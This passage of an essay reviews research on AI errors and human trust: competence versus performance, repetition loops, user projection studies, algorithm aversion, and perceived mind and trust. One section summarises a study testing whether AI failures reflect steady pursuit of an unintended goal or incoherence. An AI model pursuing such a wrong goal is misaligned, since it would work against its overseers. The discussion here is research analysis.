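*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) sets a higher standard by treating a belief as a commitment. Someone who holds a belief keeps it over time, notices when it conflicts with other claims or with evidence, and gives it up on finding that it is mistaken. On this view, a contradiction matters less than how the system responds to it. A chatbot that gives way to every objection fails the standard because it changes its answer without having found a mistake. One that checks the timetable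 again and withdraws its first answer comes closer to meeting it.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. Firestone (2020) uses the distinction in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* to ask when a machine's strange failures reveal a deep difference from humans and when they are superficial. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The two can differ, as when a student does well by cheating or knows the material but fails because she is nervous.

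They complain that researchers usually apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a good result hides a lack of competence, but seldom that a bad result hides competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways this can happen:

- The test may demand an irrelevant skill. Models often show a better grasp of grammar when researchers compare the probabilities they assign to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers ask which sentence is better.
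- The model may have too little computation. One model filled a blank in a sentence about glow sticks and jars incorrectly after a few internal steps, and correctly after more.
- Another process may interfere. Some small networks had learned a general method for a type of addition but kept making mistakes until they lost the answers they had memorized earlier.

Unequal test conditions can also mislead. In one comparison, people did better than models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

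*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which researchers ignore people's slips when judging human competence but expect nearly perfect scores from models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of bias as the opposite of anthropomorphism and calls it "anthropodenial", a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal.

The distinction would be useless if it could excuse every failure. To show that something other than a lack of competence caused a failure, researchers need to remove the suspected cause and see whether performance recovers. Some repetition loops pass this test, because changing how the program picks tokens reduces them without changing the model. A miscount of mugs might pass too, if the model counted correctly with a sharper picture or more time. If no change produces the right count, the best explanation is that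 the model can't count mugs.

### People who get stuck in loops

In transient global amnesia, a person suddenly stops forming lasting memories, usually for several hours and never for more than a day. According to the *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*, patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. They seem troubled and keep asking what time it is and what is going on. But they are awake, know who they are, and can still cook or drive a car.

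*An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* describes Mr. H., a 55-year-old schoolteacher who went to meet his daughter in a department store in 1957. About 35 minutes after he left her briefly, he was bewildered and asking where he was. His daughter, a physician, noticed that he kept repeating the same questions. His neurological examination was normal, and by the next day his memory had recovered except for the missing hours. *Two attacks of transient global amnesia within a year* includes the account of another patient, who wandered around the house without knowing why but remembered feeling lucid and having a very clear mind.

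Mr. H. was conscious while he kept repeating his questions, so a loop can't show by itself that experience is absent. His case also gives us no reason to think that a looping chatbot is conscious, because our evidence that he was conscious is that he had a human brain and that other people with the condition have described afterward what it felt like.

The two kinds of loop also have nearly opposite causes. Mr. H. repeated his questions because he had lost the memory of asking them, whereas a language model tends to repeat a line because the earlier copies are still in its input. When an agent checks the same folder forty times, the record of its earlier checks may be causing the repetition, so people who conclude that it can't remember the last attempt may be wrong. An agent can also loop by forgetting, though, if its program deletes the record of what it has tried.

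### Splitting error into bias and variance

Even if a single contradiction says little, the pattern of a system's errors over many attempts might show whether it is pursuing a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

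error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose three systems each count the pages of a ten-page file four times.

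| System | Counts | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Scattered | 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mixed | 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The steady system's average is 12, which is 2 too high, so its squared error is 4. The scattered system's squared error is also 4, but it is a different kind of error, because the average is correct and each individual count is off by 2.

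Hägele and colleagues measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice tests, programming problems and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice tests, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

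Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so the larger models may not have contradicted themselves more. For example, a small model with a bias² of 6 and a variance of 2 has an error-incoherence of 25 percent. If a large model has a bias² of 0.2 and a variance of 0.8, its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is 80 percent because bias has shrunk faster than variance.

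The researchers predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will tend to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. They add that bias could dominate instead if developers trained a system on a badly chosen objective. Their prediction is reasonable, but high variance doesn't show that a system has no goals. A beginner at darts who aims at the bullseye may scatter her throws all around it, with high variance and almost no bias.

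In one of their experiments, they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing network size reduced bias more than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps. Incoherent errors are therefore evidence against a stable wrong goal, but a system that makes them may still be pursuing the right goal inconsistently.

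Low variance doesn't prove that a system has a goal either. The steady page counter may get 12 every time because it counts the covers, which doesn't mean that it wants the file to be longer.

### Agency, experience and ability

These failures are most relevant to whether a system has agency. If a system produces a different plan each time it gets the same request, it has no settled plan, and the more often this happens, the less its beliefs and goals can explain its behavior. Consistency varies between tasks, so an agent may have no stable view about Sunday trains and still pursue a win throughout a forty-move chess game. Loops and banality are weaker evidence against agency than contradictions, because changing the settings or instructions can remove them without changing the model.

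These failures are almost no evidence about whether a machine has experience. Rousse gives the example of a cat that has learned to expect food when it hears a tin opener. The cat can't examine its expectation or give reasons for it, but there is still something it is like to be that cat. Rousse considers it highly unlikely that current language models have unified experience. Others may disagree, but settling the matter would require arguments about how such systems are built and what consciousness requires. We have no good estimate of how often a machine with feelings would loop or contradict itself, so we can't say that these failures are more likely in a machine without feelings.

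A single failure shows only that a system can fail at that task under those conditions. Repeated attempts can show more about its ability. If a system counts 12 pages in a 10-page file every time, however the request is worded, it can't count that file's pages. If its counts scatter around 10, averaging several will give a good answer. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged but left bias unchanged. When someone asks for only one count, either system could be off by two pages.

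## Whether people infer too much about ability from single mistakes

Users seldom know how much more likely a weak AI system is than a capable one to make a particular mistake, but they have long experience of the mistakes people make. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that users rely on this experience. They call this human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for an AI system, and that what looks similar to people is also similar for an AI system.

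### Why an easy mistake counts for so much

The theory starts with how people judge one another. It assumes that a person's chance of succeeding at a task rises with their ability in the subject and falls with the task's difficulty. Failing an easy task therefore suggests low ability, since nearly everyone succeeds at easy tasks, and succeeding at a hard one suggests high ability, since few people do. Designers of school tests make the same assumptions when they turn answers into scores.

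The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be able or weak, and that able systems fail an easy task 2 percent of the time and weak ones 40 percent. After one failure, the chance that the system is able is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40) ≈ 0.05

Now suppose that the failure rates are 10 percent for able systems and 15 percent for weak ones. The same failure then leaves a much higher chance:

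0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15) = 0.40

The rates of 2 and 40 percent might describe people counting mugs, and the rates of 10 and 15 percent might describe AI systems doing the same task. An observer who judged an AI system by the human rates would lose almost all confidence in it after one miscount, when the mistake justified only a slightly lower opinion.

Dreyfuss and Raux let people project to different degrees. In their model, the difficulty that an observer thinks a task has for an AI system is

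λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). They derive this formula by supposing that the observer starts from the difficulty for people and adjusts it using a rough impression of what the AI finds hard. The rougher the impression, the larger λ should be.

On this account, projection is a sensible way to reason with little information, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it an error. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the false assumption but might learn more slowly. Raux goes further in an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), saying that projection leads people to "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes." Whether they overreact depends on how well human difficulty predicts a particular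 system's failures.

### Predicting a chatbot's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux looked for a case in which a problem's difficulty for people does not predict whether an AI will get it right. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the adults. Its error rate was roughly one in five whether people found the problems easy or hard.

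Current models would surely solve nearly all of these problems, but the experiments are still useful evidence of how people reason about an AI system whose mistakes don't follow the human pattern.

The researchers asked 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person had solved each problem, and 911 others to predict whether ChatGPT had. Participants tried each problem themselves first and earned money for accuracy. For every ten-point rise in difficulty, predictions fell by nearly 7 points for a person and about 3 points for ChatGPT. The average prediction for ChatGPT, 80 percent, was almost exactly right. But participants overestimated it on easy problems, giving it about a 90 percent chance on the easiest, and underestimated it on hard ones, giving it about 65 percent on the hardest.

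The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that people projected only partly. To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people's mathematics. Those participants' predictions for other people fell by 3.5 points for every ten points of difficulty, almost the same as the predictions for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have thought of ChatGPT much as they would a person who is very good at mathematics.

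The next part of the experiment tested the effect of a single result. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had solved one of the hardest problems. They then saw whether ChatGPT, or the person, had solved a different problem, either very easy or very hard, and gave a new estimate.

As the theory predicts, a failure lowered estimates more when the failed problem was easy, but the effect was modest. On average, 9 percent of adults had got the easy failed problems wrong, and 77 percent had got the hard ones wrong. The slope that Dreyfuss and Raux report implies that an easy failure lowered estimates for ChatGPT by only about 5 percentage points more than a hard one, and estimates for a human by about 11 points more. Success on a hard problem raised estimates for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, so a problem's difficulty affected estimates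 more when ChatGPT succeeded than when it failed.

One reason may be that participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also reason directly from one task to a similar one, in which case a failure on an easy problem would seem less relevant to a hard one. The effect might therefore be larger if participants predicted performance on another easy problem.

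### Mistakes that a person might make

Two wrong answers can be equally useless to a user, but one can seem more understandable than the other. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a user's question to the closest one on a prepared list and shows its prewritten answer, which people have already checked. When it fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong subject.

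Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey might explain where in the car to install a seat, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have misheard the question in the first case.

The researchers read about 2,200 real conversations to find pairs in which users had asked the same thing in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Some parents rated how useful the answers were, and others estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers kept five pairs whose answers were equally useless but differed clearly in how reasonable they seemed. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. Of these parents, 451 saw the more reasonable bad answers and 454 saw the less reasonable ones.

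Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75 percent larger among parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes. Their estimates of how often Dewey answers correctly also fell by 80 percent more. At the end, 39 percent of them asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent used the chatbot, compared with 3.3 percent of the others, but these percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

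Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the gap between them came from which of its mistakes they happened to see. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey is usually accurate and that its strange mistakes are weaker evidence of low quality than a person's would be. The parents couldn't have known this, and they had just seen two failures in five answers. They may also have had a practical reason for their reaction. A user who gets advice on installing a car seat can guess how to reword the question, but one who gets advice on baby food has little idea what went wrong.

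Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, tested a similar idea with an industrial robot. In her laboratory, 51 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The robot pointed to each move, and the participant made it. After a round without mistakes, the robot pointed to one wrong move. For some participants this move was legal but poor, and for others it broke the rule about larger disks.

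Average trust dropped from 85 to 64 on a scale from 0 to 100, and perceived reliability dropped from 94 to 66. The faultless round contained at least 45 correct moves, because a four-disk puzzle takes at least 15 and participants solved it three times. By a simple count, the robot was still right about 98 percent of the time. This is the most direct sign in any of these experiments that people can infer too much from one mistake. But a reliability rating of 66 doesn't necessarily mean "right 66 percent of the time." Participants also had to press a mock emergency button when the robot erred, which may have made the mistake seem more serious.

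The kind of mistake made no significant difference to overall trust or perceived reliability. Participants who saw the robot break the rule gave it lower ratings only for its purpose, meaning its apparent intentions and goodwill (3.05 out of 4, compared with 3.38). Even this result is doubtful, because they didn't find it any harder to imagine making that mistake themselves. Roesler also recruited fewer people than she had planned, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in trust.

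### What a longer record changes

After seeing an AI make one mistake, people might judge its ability by how hard the problem is for humans, then stop doing so once they have seen more. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by having participants assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and showing them whether each choice succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easier problems and 23 percent of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each, so the best policy was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI.

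Someone who projects fully has trouble finding this policy. She sees the AI beat people on hard problems, concludes that it has more ability, and infers that it must beat them on easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that in their model such a person never settles on using the AI for only one kind of task, even when that would be best, and instead uses it for everything or nothing. If she uses it for nothing, she can continue that way indefinitely, because she sees no results that might change her mind. Similarly, a user who gives up on a chatbot after one baffling mistake won't see how well it answers other questions.

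The researchers tried to vary how much people projected by changing how they presented the AI. Fifty-nine participants saw "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, while 58 others saw a "black box" described without human references. After the 60 rounds, participants made a final choice about whether to give the AI ten more problems of each kind. Thirty-four percent of the Morgan group gave all of them to the AI, compared with 15 percent of the black box group. Fifty-five percent of the Morgan group and 73 percent of the black box group chose the best policy.

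Most people in both groups, including those who dealt with Morgan, therefore worked out the pattern. The groups were also small. An earlier run, with 150 and 159 people, likewise found less overuse with the black box but no increase in how often people made the best choice. The researchers thought participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labeled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" in the later run.

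Giving the AI every problem was also a fairly small mistake. With these success rates, the best policy would solve about 14.4 of the 20 final problems, the AI alone about 13.2, and people alone about 10.1. Someone who rejected the AI because it failed too many easy problems would fall short of the best policy by more than three times as much as someone who gave it all 20.

### An experiment that found no penalty for easy mistakes

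The bidding experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, seems to contradict the theory. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, writing the instructions themselves, and earned 50 cents for each success.

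The bidding rules encouraged participants to bid what using the tool was worth to them. A computer drew a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Bidding more than the tool was worth risked a loss, and bidding less risked missing a good deal. Someone who cared only about average earnings should therefore bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success.

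| Mistakes in ten attempts | Bid if the tool kept the same success rate | Average bid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Four extra mistakes lowered the average bid by 6 cents, although the tool's record alone would have justified a fall of 20 cents. Participants seem to have been too cautious about a tool that rarely failed, but not very sensitive to further failures. They may have doubted their own instructions more than the tool, which would lower every bid. Everyone saw at least one mistake, so the first one may also have caused most of the reduction in bids. Testing this would require a group that saw ten successes.

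The average bid was 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a true gap of about 3 cents, roughly how much two extra mistakes lowered bids. Two other results suggest there may be an effect. Easy mistakes lowered participants' questionnaire ratings of AI's usefulness more than hard ones did. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy mistakes also bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers found this last result while exploring the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

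The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a participant who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones. The earlier illustration can show why this matters. Keep the failure rates on an easy task at 2 percent for an able system and 40 percent for a weak one, and suppose that the able system succeeds at a hard task 60 percent of the time and the weak one 4.4 percent. After an easy failure and a hard success, the chance that the system is able is

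(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.044) ≈ 0.41

After an easy success and a hard failure, it is

(0.98 × 0.40) / (0.98 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.956) ≈ 0.41

The answers match because these numbers fit the Rasch model, one of the simplest models used in test design. In that model, if everyone attempts the same tasks, estimates of ability depend only on the number of correct answers. A participant who assumed that each diagram was as hard for the tool as for people could therefore make the same bid whichever diagrams the tool got wrong. Other versions of the theory allow some difference, but the large penalty for a mistake on an easy task appears only when people see that mistake by itself.

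Anthis and colleagues had predicted a penalty for a different reason. They expected easy mistakes to make the tool seem unpredictable, which would lead cautious people to pay less for it. To explain why this didn't happen, they distinguish alignment (how well a tool's pattern of success matches what a user expected) from clarity (how certain the user is about that pattern). A calculator is unlike any person, since it is superb at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it because they know exactly what it can do.

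In the diagram experiment, a pattern of failing on simple diagrams was about as easy to learn as a pattern of failing on complicated ones. The researchers always showed the diagrams in roughly ascending or descending order of difficulty and summarized the results. Participants may therefore have understood the pattern about equally well in both cases, even though mistakes on simple diagrams matched their expectations less well. People knew much less about what to expect from ChatGPT in mathematics after one answer, or from Dewey after two strange mistakes, so they had more reason to fall back on what they knew about humans.

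This explanation is plausible but untested, and the experiments also differed in their tasks, their AI systems and what participants did. Anthis and colleagues propose directly varying how easy the error pattern is to spot, for example by making the tool fail either at random or whenever a label contains an unusual character. They expect people to use the tool less when its error pattern is hard to spot than when it is merely unlike a human's.

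### When a more capable model does worse

Users often have to decide whether a model's answer on one subject is evidence of how it will do on another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule people follow for this the "human generalization function". Its inputs are a question, the model's answer and a second question, and its output is a person's belief about whether the model will answer the second question correctly.

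Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of people predicting a language model's performance, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects including mathematics, literature and law. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. This is evidence that one mistake does not generally ruin people's opinion of a model. People seem to apply what they learn only to questions that look related, and to treat a mistake about physics as irrelevant to Japanese literature.

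The researchers then chose pairs that were likely to change people's minds, so the full collection can't show how common such changes are. But the changes are systematic, since a small language model trained on the examples could predict them from the text of the questions better than larger and newer models could.

This kind of reasoning can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler, single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic, but a user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

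Suppose each user asks ten questions of every kind she trusts her model with. The arithmetic model answers all ten of its questions correctly. The more capable model gets 20 right and 10 wrong, so its accuracy in use is only 67 percent. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs *c* points, the totals are

arithmetic model: 10  
more capable model: 20 − 10c

The more capable model is better when *c* is below 1 and worse when *c* is above 1. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined their predictions of people's beliefs with the actual performance of language models. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

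The harm in this case comes from people inferring too much from successes. The result is also partly simulated, because the researchers predicted where people would use each model rather than observing it. Real users would presumably notice some of the wrong answers and stop asking those questions. This would be harder in a subject where they can't check the answers, which may be why they wanted help.

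### Mistakes by machines and by people

If people infer a lot from a machine's mistakes, they might do the same with a person's. The best-known comparison is in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Across five studies, participants predicted either how well business students would do or how US states would rank by number of airline passengers. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information. Some participants first saw how accurate the model was, some saw how accurate a person was (usually themselves), some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's predictions would determine their pay.

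The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and nearly twice as large in forecasts about states. But in each of the four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Among participants who saw both the model's and the human forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

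Confidence ratings from the first study suggest why. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in themselves at 2.70. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in it to 2.49. Participants who had seen their own forecasts rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, which was not significantly lower than 2.70. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts were about equally confident in the model (2.63) and in themselves (2.66), although the model's forecasts were better.

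It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model, because the researchers had described it as sophisticated and its forecasts for students were off by an average of about 23 percentile points. Their mistake was to hold these errors against the model and then choose a forecaster with larger ones. They also weren't reacting to a single mistake, since they saw 10 or 15 forecasts, few of which would have been exactly right.

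These results don't mean that people distrust algorithms from the start. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm, which is consistent with the higher initial confidence in the model that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. People may begin with high expectations of a machine and lose more confidence when it disappoints them. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could account for some of both patterns, since it makes people too optimistic about some tasks and too pessimistic about others.

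The theoretical paper *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people often underestimate AI most where working with it would help them most, and cites algorithm aversion in support. The confidence ratings that Dietvorst and colleagues report don't show this pattern. After participants saw only the model's forecasts, their confidence in it was 0.55 points lower in the first student study, where its advantage was modest, and 0.06 and 0.41 points lower in the two airline studies, where it was about twice as accurate as people. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed, but it gives no reason to think that the aversion grows with the benefit of using the model.

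### From one system to another

A mistake can also damage the reputation of systems that had nothing to do with it. In *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), participants read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case, and others read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky.

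The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. Longoni and colleagues found gaps of about half a point to a full point in further experiments, including one with a nationally representative sample and one with people who worked or had trained in technology. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 people. The effect did not depend on people's scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI.

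They explain this by saying that people see algorithms as much alike. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of people doing it at 4.46. In one experiment, some participants also read that states hire different contractors whose algorithms have little in common. These participants rated the expected failure of the second algorithm at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who hadn't read this, and their rating was not significantly different from the one for a person. The gap between algorithm and person also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision using the algorithm's calculation.

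Participants might simply have expected algorithms to be worse at calculating benefits, whatever had happened in Arkansas. The simplest test would have been to include a group that read about no failure, but none of these experiments did. Still, the note about contractors gave no reason to think algorithms more accurate in general, so its effect supports the explanation based on similarity. In several experiments, the researchers also told everyone that 35 to 40 percent of such calculations are wrong, to give both groups the same starting point.

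This may affect what people do. After reading about an algorithm's failure, people said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits they needed if their own state used an algorithm. Their average answer was 3.15, compared with 2.63 after a person's failure, on a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply." Most people in both groups still leaned toward applying.

Whether this generalization is a mistake depends on what the systems share. Two states' benefit calculators, built by different contractors, may have little in common besides being called algorithms. Chatbots from different companies can share more, since they are trained on much of the same text. Models from several companies failed the same question about steaming mugs. If two products run on the same model, a mistake by one is good evidence about the other.

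## Whether people who see less mind in a machine trust it less

A machine that seems mindless after getting stuck in a loop, or more minded after correcting a typo, won't necessarily lose or gain trust. People trust a kitchen scale to weigh flour, though hardly anyone thinks it has a mind, and they don't rely on a cat for advice even though it seems to have a good deal of mind. Whether trust changes may depend on which kind of mind people see in the machine and what they want it to do.

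People who see agency in a machine may expect it to be competent, because planning and self-control help with most tasks, while those who see experience in it may care about it or think that it cares about them. Errors can also lower trust without changing how much mind people see in the machine. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot errors and apologies, one participant wouldn't be angry at a chatbot over a single mistake but probably wouldn't use it again, because they expected it to make another. A person could reason the same way about a vending machine without seeing any mind in it.

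If these effects simply add up, an error changes trust by

d + a × b

where *d* is the error's direct effect, *a* is how much it changes perceived mind, and *b* is how much trust changes with each point of perceived mind. Suppose an error lowers perceived agency by 0.5 points, each point of agency is worth 0.4 points of trust, and the direct effect is a loss of 1 point. Trust then falls by 1.2 points, of which only 0.2 come from the change in perceived mind. If either *a* or *b* is zero, perceived mind plays no part, however far trust falls.

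To estimate *b*, researchers have to change what people believe about the machine's mind and see whether trust changes too. Comparing people who see more mind in a machine with people who see less isn't enough, because they may also differ in other ways, such as how much they like technology.

### Two games with robots

Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, did this with two money games. In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to a partner, who has no say. In the trust game, whatever the player sends is worth three times as much to the partner, who then decides how much to return. If a player starts with 10 dollars, sends *x*, and gets back a share *s* of the tripled amount, she ends up with

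10 − x + 3sx = 10 + (3s − 1)x

Sending money pays only if the partner returns more than a third. A player who expects an even split should send everything and finish with 15 dollars. A gift in the dictator game never pays, so the researchers treat it as a measure of altruism.

In one experiment, 730 people played both games with bots whose pictures ranged from very machinelike to very human. Bots that people rated higher on experience received more in the dictator game, and bots rated higher on agency received more in the trust game. Perceived experience accounted for 91 percent of the variation in gifts, and perceived agency for 65 percent of the variation in trust. These percentages are high partly because they are based on the average amount for each picture, and judging from the reported statistics, there were only six pictures. The result is also a correlation, and Oudah and colleagues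 point out that an attractive face might raise both the ratings and the payments.

Oudah and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 150 people, that changed the robot's description instead of its picture. They told participants whether the robot could feel pain and whether it had agency, meaning that it could plan actions and exercise self-control. Participants gave more in the dictator game to robots described as able to feel pain, with or without agency. In the trust game, they sent more to robots described as having agency, whether or not the robots could feel pain. The researchers use the term "specificity of mind" for this pattern, in which perceiving different dimensions of mind leads to different kinds of social behavior.

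This is good evidence that beliefs about agency can change trust, so *b* isn't always zero. But a robot that can't plan presumably can't decide to return money either, so participants could almost tell from the description whether their partner was able to cooperate. Trusting a partner to be fair also differs from trusting a chatbot to be right, and neither game included an error.

### Independence and threat

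Some kinds of agency don't make a machine seem safe to depend on. Pauketat and colleagues had people read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that did calculations and searched for information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then decided to read about wind instead of doing math. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze.

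Describing AI as sentient raised perceived mind more than describing it as autonomous did. Across the four experiments, the sentience description also did more to increase moral consideration for AI, such as agreement that AI systems deserve respectful treatment. The autonomy description made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, while the sentience description did so in only one of three.

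These effects came from manipulating people's beliefs, and the moral results fit the finding that perceived experience increases altruism. The result for harm complicates the link between agency and trust. Self-control might make a partner seem dependable, but many users would not want an assistant to show agency by abandoning its calculations to read about the weather. Pauketat and colleagues report no measure of trust in Corion, so we can't say whether people would have relied on it less.

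The two beliefs are also hard to change separately. People who read that Corion was sentient saw it as more autonomous, and this effect was larger than the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience.

### Taking a chatbot's advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured trust in a way closer to everyday use. They asked 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could switch to it. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as people's own first answers.

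Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for 20 other mental states. The researchers grouped ten of these, including planning, memory and reasoning, under "intelligence", which is close to agency. Ratings of the other ten, including happiness, fear and guilt, measured experience.

When the advice disagreed with their own answer, participants switched 58 percent of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence switched more often, and those who rated it higher on experience switched somewhat less often. People who thought it more likely to be conscious did not switch more (r = −0.10), and the data gave strong evidence against a positive relationship.

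As in the trust game, agency was associated with trust and experience was not. This agreement is encouraging because the tasks are so different. But Colombatto and colleagues did not manipulate participants' beliefs, and some of their intelligence items, such as "knowing", come close to measuring whether people think ChatGPT is competent. People who think ChatGPT knows a lot have a reason to take its advice about populations whether or not they think it has a mind, just as they would consult an atlas.

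The relationship was also not very steep. An intelligence rating 10 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 100, was associated with roughly 3 percentage points more switching. Even if the whole association were causal, an error would have to lower perceived intelligence by about 30 points to reduce switching by 10 percentage points.

Participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust in its advice in general (r = 0.25), but they didn't follow the advice more. A researcher who used only a questionnaire would have concluded that people who see more consciousness in a chatbot also trust it more.

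The accuracy of the advice had no relationship to ratings of ChatGPT's mind, even among participants who gave the ratings afterward. Participants didn't learn which answers were right, and few people know enough about populations to catch a mistake, so this result is only weak evidence that errors don't affect perceived mind.

### More humanlike, but not more trusted

Companies can also design a chatbot to seem more or less human. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a name, used emojis and informal language, varied the speed of its replies, and was warm and curious about the user. The least humanlike version was quick, neutral and factual.

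People rated the first version as more humanlike, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but sent it no more money in a trust game. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small average difference in the money sent. The humanlike design did lead people to write more, so it was strong enough to affect behavior.

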